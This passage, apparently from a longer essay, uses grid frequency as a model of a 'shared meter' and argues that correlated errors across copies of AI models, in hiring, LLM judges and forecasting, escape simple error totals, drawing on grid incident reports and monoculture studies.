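# Harms from Correlated AI Behaviour That No Shared Meter Shows

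## What does grid frequency show, and what does it miss?

An electricity grid connects millions of devices whose owners switch them on and off for unrelated reasons, so most of the ups and downs in demand cancel out. But when many devices have the same control settings and meet the same trigger, they switch together and affect the whole grid.

Copies of an AI model resemble such a fleet of devices. One model may answer questions, screen job applications and place orders for thousands of organisations at once. The copies share the same trained parameters, so an input that causes an error in one will tend to cause the same error in the others. Models from different developers can also share weaknesses if they learned from similar data. *Correlated AI behaviour* means that many AI instances (running copies of a model) act or err in similar ways more often than they would if they behaved independently.

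*Grid frequency* is the rate at which alternating current cycles, nominally 50 times a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. It rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, so it changes when many devices switch on or off together. This makes it a *shared meter*, which is one measured quantity that sums the effect of all participants, is visible to those responsible almost at once and has a known safe range. Nobody has such a meter for AI. If many copies of a model make the same mistake, the effects may end up in market prices, published text or people's beliefs, and no single measurement covers all of these.

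Grid frequency is about as good as a shared meter gets, so it is a useful standard of comparison, but it is less perfect than it looks. Its record includes a collective failure that operators brought under control in nine minutes and a small error that took them 44 hours to trace.

### Why frequency adds up what everyone does

Large power stations generate electricity with heavy spinning machines that turn in step with the alternating current. The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so if a large block of demand disappears while the turbines keep supplying the same power, the surplus speeds up the machines and the frequency rises.

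The size of the effect follows from school mechanics. A rotating mass with moment of inertia J and angular speed ω holds kinetic energy E = ½Jω². A surplus of power ΔP raises that energy at the rate ΔP = Jω × dω/dt. Substituting for J and converting angular speed to frequency gives what engineers call the swing equation, where f0 is the nominal frequency:

rate of change of frequency = f0 × ΔP / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

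If a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy loses 1 GW of load, its frequency starts to rise at 50 × 1 / (2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second. A loss of 2 GW doubles the rate. The rate is the same whether the lost gigawatt was one aluminium smelter or a million small heaters.

This simple form holds only for the first moments. Automatic controls then cut or raise generation, and the frequency settles at an offset that is again proportional to the imbalance. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, puts the ratio of imbalance to offset in Continental Europe at about 30,000 MW per hertz in *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021). A lasting error of 600 MW anywhere from Portugal to Poland therefore shifts the frequency by about 0.02 Hz, or 20 millihertz (mHz).

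Summation is also why correlation matters so much on a grid. If N devices fluctuate independently, the spread of their total grows only with the square root of N, while the grid's stored energy grows roughly with N. Noise should therefore shrink as one over the square root of the grid's size. Rydin Gorjão, Jumar and colleagues (2020), in *Open data base analysis of scaling and spatio-temporal properties of power grid*, tested this on recordings from twelve synchronous areas (regions whose generators all turn in step), from the Faroe Islands to Continental Europe. The prediction held approximately over four orders of magnitude of population, up to a size at which the noise stopped falling.

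Correlated switching does not cancel out the way independent switching does. A million 1 kW heaters, each on or off with even odds, draw 500 MW on average. If they switch independently, the total typically differs from that average by about 0.5 MW, which no operator would notice. If one faulty signal turns off every heater that is running, the grid instantly loses about 500 MW of load, a thousand times the usual variation.

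Flows on individual lines also add up, at least in the linear approximation that engineers commonly use for active power, the part of electrical power that does net work. Each megawatt entering the grid at a given point spreads over the lines in fixed shares that depend on the layout of the network and on where the power leaves it. If a line carries 30% of whatever enters at A and 10% of whatever enters at B, then 100 MW at A and 200 MW at B put 30 + 20 = 50 MW on it. Location matters for line flows but not for frequency, yet an operator can still compute the total from the parts. Because the flows on all the lines at a substation must add to zero, operators can also catch broken instruments by checking that sum, a check that ENTSO-E lists among its members' best practices.

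Power imbalances add up, but the damage they cause does not. A frequency deviation of a few hundredths of a hertz harms nobody, and neither does a second one added to it. Harm begins at thresholds where automatic equipment acts. Controllers first call up reserves, then start to cut off customers. Well beyond that point, at 47.5 Hz and 52.5 Hz, all connected generation and devices in Continental Europe disconnect themselves, according to ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018). An extra hundred megawatts of imbalance can therefore do more harm than the first thousand if it triggers one of these steps.

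Power imbalances add up, so operators can convert a threshold into a budget for total losses. The Continental European operators hold about 3,000 MW of fast-acting reserve, which matches the largest sudden loss they plan for. Two simultaneous losses of 1,500 MW would use all of it, and a third would exceed it. A similar budget for AI errors would first require a common unit for errors as different as a wrong diagnosis and a bad trade.

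Grid frequency is easy to measure. Jumar, Maaß and colleagues (2021), in *Database of Power Grid Frequency Measurements*, recorded it mostly from ordinary wall sockets in offices and hotels, and found that electrical noise in the buildings disturbed the result by less than a millihertz. Each controllable power plant also measures the frequency locally and adjusts its output in response, so hundreds of plants can share a sudden change in load without exchanging messages.

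Frequency can differ briefly from place to place within a grid. When Rydin Gorjão and colleagues compared synchronised recordings across Continental Europe, the changes from one second to the next in Istanbul were unrelated to those in Karlsruhe. A site 1,000 km from Karlsruhe took about three to five seconds to move in step with it, and over periods of about ten seconds or more the whole area moved almost as one. A single common component accounted for 99.2% of the variance. Ten seconds is a very short time for an operator, but it can be rather long in a cascade of automatic disconnections.

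### Data centres in northern Virginia

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV transmission line in northern Virginia out of service. Protection equipment cleared the fault correctly, as it does many times a year on any large grid. But data centres protect their computers with devices that monitor the incoming voltage and switch to batteries and on-site generators when it dips, and a great many of these devices detected the same dip.

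PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, describes two waves. The first removed 2,970 MW of demand. With so much load gone the local voltage jumped, and the disturbance sent another 1,099 MW of data centres to their backup supplies. Total load on the PJM system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW and the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. (The two waves sum to 4,069 MW. PJM's preliminary account does not reconcile the figures; some load may have returned between the waves, or other demand may have risen.)

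Grid frequency registered the disturbance as intended. In *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), Mark Henry, chief engineer at the regional reliability body Texas RE, reports a rapid frequency spike across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous area that covers most of eastern North America. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the *area control error*, a running measure of the imbalance in one operator's territory, back inside its limit within nine minutes, where the applicable standard allows thirty. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

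A smaller event of the same type hit the region two years earlier, on 10 July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected at once. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's grid standards, reports that the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and settled back over about four minutes. In proportion, losing the 2,970 MW of the first wave in 2026 would raise the frequency by about 0.093 Hz. Two hobbyists with monitors at home, in Virginia and Ohio, recorded a rise to almost 60.1 Hz that morning, as one of them reports under the name kilovar1959 in *Three Points on One Interconnection*. Few other industrial accidents can be measured from a wall socket two states away. The readings are roughly what we would expect if the effects of load losses on frequency add up, but the evidence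 is weak because the instruments were amateur ones and stored energy and starting frequency differ from day to day.

### The setting that no reading revealed

The 2024 event also showed the main gap in what grid frequency measures. A lightning arrester had failed on a 230 kV line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service. Each attempt caused another brief voltage dip, for a total of six in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Most of the lasting loss came at the third dip, about sixteen seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off for hours.

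NERC learned the reason from the data-centre owners. Many facilities used a control scheme that counts voltage disturbances. Typically, three within one minute switch the facility to its backup supply, where it stays until somebody reconnects it by hand. This makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips suggest that worse may follow. Utilities also had good reasons to let a line try to reconnect several times. Together, the two practices took more than a gigawatt of load off the grid without any utility equipment disconnecting it, which the grid's operators had not anticipated.

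Grid frequency shows an imbalance between supply and demand only once it occurs, so no frequency reading could have revealed the switch. On the afternoon of 10 July, the meter would have hovered around 60 Hz whether every data centre in Virginia used the counting scheme or none did. The scheme was a *latent exposure*, a shared weakness that exists before any event and shows only when something triggers it. A flaw that all copies of an AI model inherit from training is also a latent exposure, because the copies' outputs look ordinary until an input triggers the flaw.

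Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the weakness spread widely without anyone choosing it. As the industry grew, builders copied reference designs from campus to campus, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He insists that no individual setting was wrong. Savalia works for the industry he is discussing and wants it to write its own rules before regulators do, but on this point his account fits NERC's. It also explains why nobody raised an alarm, since the transfer to backup power counted as a success inside each building.

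Engineers' remedy is an inventory. In a May 2026 alert, NERC asked grid planners, among other things, to collect the settings of data centres' backup systems so that they can calculate in advance how much load a given dip would remove. This work is laborious and depends on owners handing over the files, but frequency measurements cannot replace it.

Knowing about an exposure does not remove it, either. NERC published its review in January 2025, but the next month another 1,500 MW or so of load disconnected in the same part of Virginia, and the event of July 2026 was about two and a half times as large. Computational loads were not subject to NERC's reliability standards at the time. The federal regulator had ordered NERC to change that on 16 July 2026, six days before the July event, and PJM expects requirements for staying connected through a disturbance only in 2027. The meter worked each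 time, but the operators had no authority over the settings.

### A blackout that ran through voltage

In Virginia the second wave of disconnections spread through voltage, which the frequency meter does not measure. On 28 April 2025 voltage problems brought down the whole grid of mainland Spain and Portugal, in what ENTSO-E calls the most severe European blackout in over twenty years and the first of its kind.

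Unlike frequency, voltage is local to each point on the grid. It depends heavily on *reactive power*, the power that moves back and forth between equipment and the network in each cycle without doing net work. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. Suitably controlled generators and coils called shunt reactors absorb it, which keeps the voltage down. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so a surplus in Andalusia raises the voltage there but doesn't show on a meter in Switzerland.

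*Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) takes the sequence of events from the investigating expert panel's factual report. At 12:32:00 the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations. At 12:32:57 an overvoltage protection device disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Badajoz lost about 725 MW at 12:33:16, and several provinces lost roughly 930 MW over the next two seconds. Some of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and pushed more plants past their own trip settings. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 their grid had collapsed.

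The loss did show up in the grid frequency. The panel later used frequency to estimate that about 2.2 GW of generation was lost in the twenty seconds after the Granada event, slightly more than the 2 GW it could find in the records of individual plants. Frequency therefore gave a better total than the plant records, but it was close to worthless as a warning. At 30,000 MW per hertz, a loss of 2.2 GW moves the Continental frequency by about 0.07 Hz. For comparison, under the operators' procedures in force in 2019, a deviation of 0.05 Hz could last fifteen minutes before anyone had to act.

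The automatic defence that depends on frequency failed for the same reason. When frequency falls far enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers to restore the balance between generation and demand. The relays in both countries acted as designed, but they could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature", according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of active power but does not remove a surplus of reactive power, and may add to that surplus by unloading the lines.

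The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had argued within two months that the incident was a matter of voltage control and had nothing to do with a lack of inertia, the stored kinetic energy in the swing equation. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in where the blame falls. The panel, which had 49 members and chairs from two operators unaffected by the blackout, agrees that overvoltage was the mechanism. But its list of contributing factors is longer and includes some on the grid's own side. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power and so did not respond to voltage at all. Many protection settings did not comply with the rules or did not suit the system's needs, which is another case of latent exposure, spread over many owners.

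The permitted voltage range was also part of the problem. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect. The transformer near Granada tripped when the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, within both limits, because the protection device monitored the 220 kV side. An operator could therefore have seen a correct reading within the official range seconds before the cascade began.

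The panel then took until October 2025 to establish what had happened and until March 2026 to explain why, almost eleven months in all. Even on a grid full of instruments, a failure that is detected quickly can take months to understand. Harms from AI systems can be slow even to detect.

### A frozen measurement and six lost minutes

In January 2019, Continental Europe's grid frequency was slightly too low for almost two days, by 30 mHz on average, and for most of that time nobody could explain why (ENTSO-E, *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, 2019).

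Each operator steers by its area control error, which in European practice has two terms:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + K × frequency deviation

K is the area's share of the roughly 30,000 MW per hertz mentioned above. One area's export is another's import, so actual and scheduled exports each sum to zero over the whole synchronous area. Adding up all the control errors therefore leaves only the frequency term, so the total is negative when the frequency is low.

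On 10 January the frequency was low and the total was positive. The two coordination centres, Amprion in Germany and Swissgrid in Switzerland, concluded that at least one operator had to be feeding wrong data into its controller, but they could not tell from the total which one.

The cause was a telecommunication line that had failed at 13:25 the day before. The failure froze the readings for four interconnectors between Germany and Austria at an export of 723 MW. German wind generation then fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the actual flow became an import of up to 330 MW. The controller at TenneT, one of the German operators, kept using the old export figure, calculated a surplus that did not exist and cut generation to remove it. This created a real shortage of up to 1,000 MW, while TenneT's screens showed perfect balance.

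Two of TenneT's checks failed to reveal the fault. As a safeguard, its controller took in two values for each line, but these matched because both came from the same frozen source. Late that evening, TenneT's staff compared line flows with the neighbouring operators by telephone. Those matched too, because they came from other instruments, which worked properly but did not feed the controller. The coordination centres had noticed the deviation after about 20.5 hours, and TenneT found its origin after 44 hours.

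Power plants in Europe change their schedules on the hour, which makes the frequency swing for some minutes every evening. At 21:02 on 10 January, this swing coincided with the smaller error, which had by then grown to about 60 mHz. The frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the lowest since 2006, and about 1,700 MW of French industrial demand disconnected automatically. Without the smaller error, the frequency would have fallen only to about 49.87 Hz. The two deviations simply added together, but the demand disconnected all at once, when almost all of Continental Europe's fast reserve was already in use.

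The monitoring rules had contained no criterion for lasting deviations below 50 mHz. A year earlier, a far smaller deviation had lasted from mid-January to early March 2018. The frequency averaged 49.996 Hz, 4 mHz too low, because the control block of Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro fed in too little power. Swissgrid (2018) saw no significant effect on security of supply. But clocks in ovens and radios keep time by counting the cycles of the current, and by March they were nearly six minutes slow.

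A shortfall of 0.004 Hz on a 50 Hz grid is 0.008%, which adds up to 346 seconds over about fifty days. The missing energy came to 113 GWh, an average of less than 100 MW, which is too little to stand out from the ordinary fluctuations of a continental grid. On a counter that never resets, such an error accumulates until it is noticeable, however small it is.

After 2019 ENTSO-E began using *electrical time*, which advances one second for every fifty cycles, to detect lasting frequency deviations. An alarm now goes off if electrical time drifts from atomic time by 6 seconds or more within 4 hours. A frequency offset of 30 mHz triggers it, because the drift reaches 8.6 seconds in that time. The 2018 deviation would not have triggered it, because the drift would have been little more than one second in 4 hours. It would still have reached 20 seconds, the older limit at which operators start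 to correct the clock, in about three days. Every such rule trades speed against sensitivity to small offsets. The problem also continued after the alarm was introduced. Continental Europe missed its frequency quality target in 2023, and ENTSO-E attributes the miss to long-lasting deviations.

In 2018, the clock could not show who owed the energy. Measured flows at the borders pointed to the control block, but not to an operator within it. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU TSOs measures kick off amid fresh frequency deviations*, Serbia's operator accused Kosovo's of drawing power that it had not contracted, while Kosovo's pointed to the north of the territory, where residents refused to pay their bills to Kosovo's authorities. ENTSO-E eventually appealed to governments. Grid frequency is easy to read because it combines everyone's contributions into one number, but for the same reason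 it cannot identify who caused a deviation.

### The properties of a shared meter

Frequency, then, is at its best with sudden imbalances of active power, needs help from a clock with slow ones, and does not register voltage problems or latent exposures until they have cost the grid generation or load. Within those limits it works because it has four properties together. A shared meter for correlated AI behaviour would need the same four:

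- It is additive. The reading depends on the total of what all participants do, and a doubled cause gives a doubled effect, so those in charge can set aside a reserve of known size.
- It is immediate, which on a grid means seconds. Elsewhere it would have to mean soon enough for someone to act before the harm has run its course.
- It is common to all. Every operator, and every hobbyist with a wall socket, reads practically the same value and needs no one's permission to do so.
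- It has a known safe range, with limits that somebody has checked against the point at which damage actually starts.

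## Why does adding up AI errors miss the harm?

The obvious way to build a shared meter for AI errors would be to count them. Suppose that five employers each use a model to screen the same 1,000 applicants, all of them qualified, and that each employer wrongly rejects 10%. That makes 100 mistakes per employer and 500 in total. The total is the same whether the employers share one model or use five models that err independently, but the applicants fare very differently:

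| | One shared model | Five independent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful rejections per applicant, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Applicants whom all five employers accept | 900 | 590 |
| Applicants whom all five employers reject | 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 applicants. If they share a model, the same 100 people receive all 500 rejections. If their models are independent, the probability that all five reject a given applicant is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so the expected number of such applicants is 0.01. A meter that sums errors reads 500 in both cases. Summing losses works on a power grid, because a lost megawatt has the same effect on frequency whoever loses it. But a rejection does far more damage to someone who already has four rejections than to someone with four acceptances.

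*Systemic failure* is the case in which every system that a person depends on fails that same person. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, argue that the step from no acceptance to one typically matters much more to a person than the step from one to two, and that average error rates miss this. To compare groups of systems with different accuracy, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had proposed a measure that we can call the *homogenisation ratio*:

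homogenisation ratio = observed rate of systemic failure / rate expected if the systems failed independently

The expected rate is the product of the individual failure rates. The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000 for the five employers that share one model, and 1 for the independent models.

The models don't have to be identical for this to matter. Suppose the five employers use different models that share one flaw, which makes them all wrongly reject the same 50 applicants. Each model's other 50 mistakes are spread independently over everyone else. The total is still 500 mistakes, but about 50 people are rejected by all five employers, and the ratio is 5,000.

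### Evidence from shared data and systems in use

The idea goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which uses *algorithmic monoculture* to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan looked at how this affects employers. They found that two firms that rank applicants independently can make better hires than two firms that share a ranking, even if the shared ranking is more accurate.

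*Picking on the Same Person* examined outcomes for applicants and whether models built with shared data or a shared base model fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for several prediction tasks on census and credit data, using either the same sample of people for every task or separate samples from the same source. Error rates hardly differed, but the models trained on a common sample generally failed the same individuals more often. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests with photographs, models trained from scratch gave more homogeneous outcomes than models built on a common base, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

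Toups and colleagues then compared commercial systems on eleven datasets, using three systems for each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, the emotion on a face and the content of a spoken command. On all eleven datasets, systemic failure was more common than it would be if the systems failed independently. On one speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%, so independent systems would all have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. The real systems all failed on 12.9%, which gives a ratio of actual to expected failures of about 5. On another speech dataset, much more accurate systems all failed on only 1% of the recordings, but the ratio was about 260. A high ratio means that the systems' failures fall on the same cases, even if few people are harmed, so we also need the rate of systemic failure itself.

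The same data show that total errors can fall without reducing the harm. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its errors on one dataset, which would count as progress in an error total. Toups and colleagues found that none of these corrections involved a text that both competing systems had also got wrong, so systemic failure did not decrease. Across all the improvements they could track, such cases made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only about 10% of the corrections.

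*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose models screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play a set of online games, and one of the company's 555 models decides from the results whether to recommend them for a position. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If ten positions each rejected applicants at that rate independently, fewer than 2 in 10,000 people would be rejected from all ten. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, or 400 in 10,000. This is also significantly higher than the paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days, so many different models score the same data.

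The hiring study counts rejections but doesn't show which were mistakes, and most applicants in its records applied only once. For comparison, the team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to matched what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same applicants. The comparison may therefore make the pymetrics result look more distinctive than it is.

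The team also asked pymetrics to run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. None was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But nobody applies to 495 jobs. When the simulation limited people to positions that shared applicants with their own, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

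### Why size does not dilute a shared error

In a large population of AI systems, mistakes sometimes average out, as the switching of individual heaters does across a large power grid. A short calculation shows when this happens.

Let N systems each make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the sum contains N variances, one for each system, and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

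variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term in the last bracket shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. With ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/N, so adding systems always reduces it. With ρ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the variance is about 0.5σ², and adding another million systems barely changes it.

The *effective number* translates this into a number of independent systems. We ask how many of them would give an average that varies just as much, set σ²/n equal to the expression above, and solve for n:

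effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes, so even a correlation of 0.01 caps it at 100.

None of this is visible in the accuracy of a single system. In the employer example, an auditor who visited all five firms would find a 10% error rate at each, whether or not they shared a model. To measure ρ, the auditor must run the same applicants through at least two systems and check whether the mistakes coincide. Rejections per applicant average 0.5 in both cases, but their variance is 0.45 with independent models and 2.25 with a shared one. That difference appears only in records that follow individual applicants across firms.

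*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows both terms of the formula in an experiment with fifteen small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The random scatter between teammates in a group of AI agents was practically uncorrelated, so averaging removes it. But different models' errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions. In one comparison, if the errors had been independent, averaging over all fifteen models should have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87, but it did not reduce the bias at all (a factor of 1.00). Mistakes in the answer key could also produce such a pattern, but removing the suspect questions changed the common error by only about 5%.

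### Harm that grows faster than the number of errors

Counting errors would mislead even if each one hit a different person, because many errors together can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a tax office can correct 200 faulty returns a day. If a bookkeeping model produces 200 faulty returns on each of five days, the office corrects them all the day they arrive and nobody waits. If the same 1,000 arrive in one day, 800 people wait overnight, then 600, 400 and 200, for a total of 2,000 days of delay. If 2,000 arrive in one day, the total is 9,000 days, so doubling the errors multiplies the delay by four and a half.

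In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a version of the result above for a fleet of AI agents built on one foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many uses). They show that a fault shared by the agents sets a minimum expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, that adding more agents cannot reduce. When the agents also defer to each other, Nagaraj and Lee describe the harm as "a fixed point rather than a sum".

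In a simple version of the model, 2% of agents err on their own, and the agents also copy half of the average error rate around them. The total rate h is then h = 2% + 0.5h, which gives 4%. If they copy nine tenths, the total rises to 20%. Testing each agent alone would show 2% in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee say that their own numbers are illustrative and that nobody has yet calibrated the model to real deployments, so it explains how harm could exceed the sum of individual errors but not by how much.

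### How often language models make the same mistake

The argument now depends on the size of ρ, which must be measured carefully because models also agree when they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. At 95% accuracy, the figure is about 90%. Models will therefore agree more often as they improve, even if they share no flaws.

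Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. On the first, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the team knew of no public link between them.

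The leaderboard models are old by now, but several teams have found the same pattern in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Developers often use models this way when training other models. On 400 pairs with known answers, the three were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The effective number of judges is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and counted as about 3.5.

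The three leading models, each from a different company, averaged 71% accuracy on a second, harder set of 300 pairs about the safety of responses. A majority vote among them was right 68% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the models at random. Three independent judges with 71% accuracy would reach about 80% by voting.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with fifteen models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent models with only 70% accuracy each would get about 95% by voting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between the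 models' errors run from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 the paper cites for human forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, three such forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

These correlations vary with the task and the measure, so ρ for legal questions is a poor guide to ρ for medical ones. A single average can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that if errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. Still, the correlations are consistently positive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and sorted the pairs by how differently the models wrote, as measured by how poorly one model's text helps to compress another's. The most dissimilar pairs still shared more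 errors than expected by chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Buying models from different companies, or even models that write differently, therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

If two models both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, their errors will coincide even if neither has learned from the other or from a common source. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Garg worked on both papers, and Raghavan co-wrote the one that started the debate.) They estimated a difficulty for each answer option and an ability for each model, and counted as excess only the agreement that these estimates could not explain. Most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly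 negative.

But Jo and colleagues then showed that this does not settle the matter, because the difficulty of a question can't be observed directly. An analyst has to infer it from how many models fail, so a flaw that all the models share looks exactly like a hard question. When they fitted their method to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have almost nothing in common. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that, for any pattern of joint failure, some set of hidden factors makes the systems look independent. The measured ρ therefore always depends on what the analyst regards as normal and on which models are in the sample.

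Two of the 2026 studies offer partial answers. Tieman and Markou's chance level already accounts for how likely the other models are to pick each wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by the ten judges built from smaller models, and the correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47 on the first dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. Their result is suggestive at best, because what is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

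Independence may also be too strict a standard, because people don't meet it either. When Toups and colleagues compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. But the models' outcomes were more uniform for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the dermatologists' were equally uniform for both.

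When every system misdiagnoses a patient, why they all fail makes no difference to that patient, and the number of such patients doesn't depend on anyone's baseline. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. A differently built system might catch the case if the existing ones share a flaw, but a more varied set of models will not help if the image is too blurred for anyone to read.

### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

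The employer example tacitly assumes that each employer accepts everyone above a fixed score. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out this assumption in arguments of this kind. In the example, each employer accepts 900 applicants, so there are more than enough jobs for all. Real employers have limited openings. If each of the five has 100 vacancies, 500 of the 1,000 applicants will go without a job whichever models the employers use. With a shared model, the next firm hires the first firm's runners-up.

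Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled large markets in which each applicant has a true value that firms can only estimate with noise. Firms either share one estimate or form their own independently, and applicants choose freely among their offers. The same number of people are hired in both cases. Under a shared estimate, everyone hired gets their first choice, because the same high score earns them offers from every firm. Under independent estimates, many have to take a job further down their list. On average, then, applicants do better with the shared estimate.

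Firms do worse when they share one estimate of each applicant than when they make independent estimates. With many independent estimates, a strong applicant is almost certain to impress someone, and under certain conditions on the noise, firms collectively hire nearly all of the best people and almost nobody else. With a shared estimate, one unlucky score rules out a strong applicant everywhere, and a weaker one is hired instead. So some individuals lose from sharing even though the average applicant gains, and they are mostly people whom firms would have wanted if they had had more accurate information. Sharing also helps people who can't apply widely, because extra applications add less to an applicant's chances.

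Kim and colleagues tested both sides of this with real résumés and language models. In one simulation, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent. In another, 30 firms had one vacancy each for 60 applicants, so 30 people had to go without a job. The market with a single model gave those hired the best average match, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job in that market, and about seven times as likely where firms chose at random. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) has a similarly reassuring result for a related hiring model, in which the possible loss of overall welfare has a firm upper limit.

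This reply is partly convincing for jobs and university places. The same people are still at the bottom of a shared ranking every time, and Peng and Garg say that their results do not address the spread of racial or social bias. Hedden and Raghavan themselves find a different objection stronger, that a single algorithm loses the information in many separate judgements. They add that combining several algorithms into one could recover it, if that is practical.

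The reply also works only for things that are rationed, such as jobs, where somebody else is hired when every model overlooks a good candidate. Many of the things people want from AI systems are not rationed, and nobody else benefits when, for example, every diagnostic model overlooks the same woman's melanoma.

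## Why are market prices not a sufficient meter for correlated AI trading?

A share price moves with the combined orders of everyone who trades the share, and anyone can look it up within seconds. If hundreds of AI traders made the same mistake, they would all push the price the same way. Nobody keeps a similar running total of wrong diagnoses or unfair rejections, so finance is the hardest case for the claim that correlated AI behaviour has no shared meter.

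The parallel with grid frequency extends to the arithmetic. Simple market models often assume that a dealer takes the other side of everyone's orders and moves the price in proportion to the imbalance:

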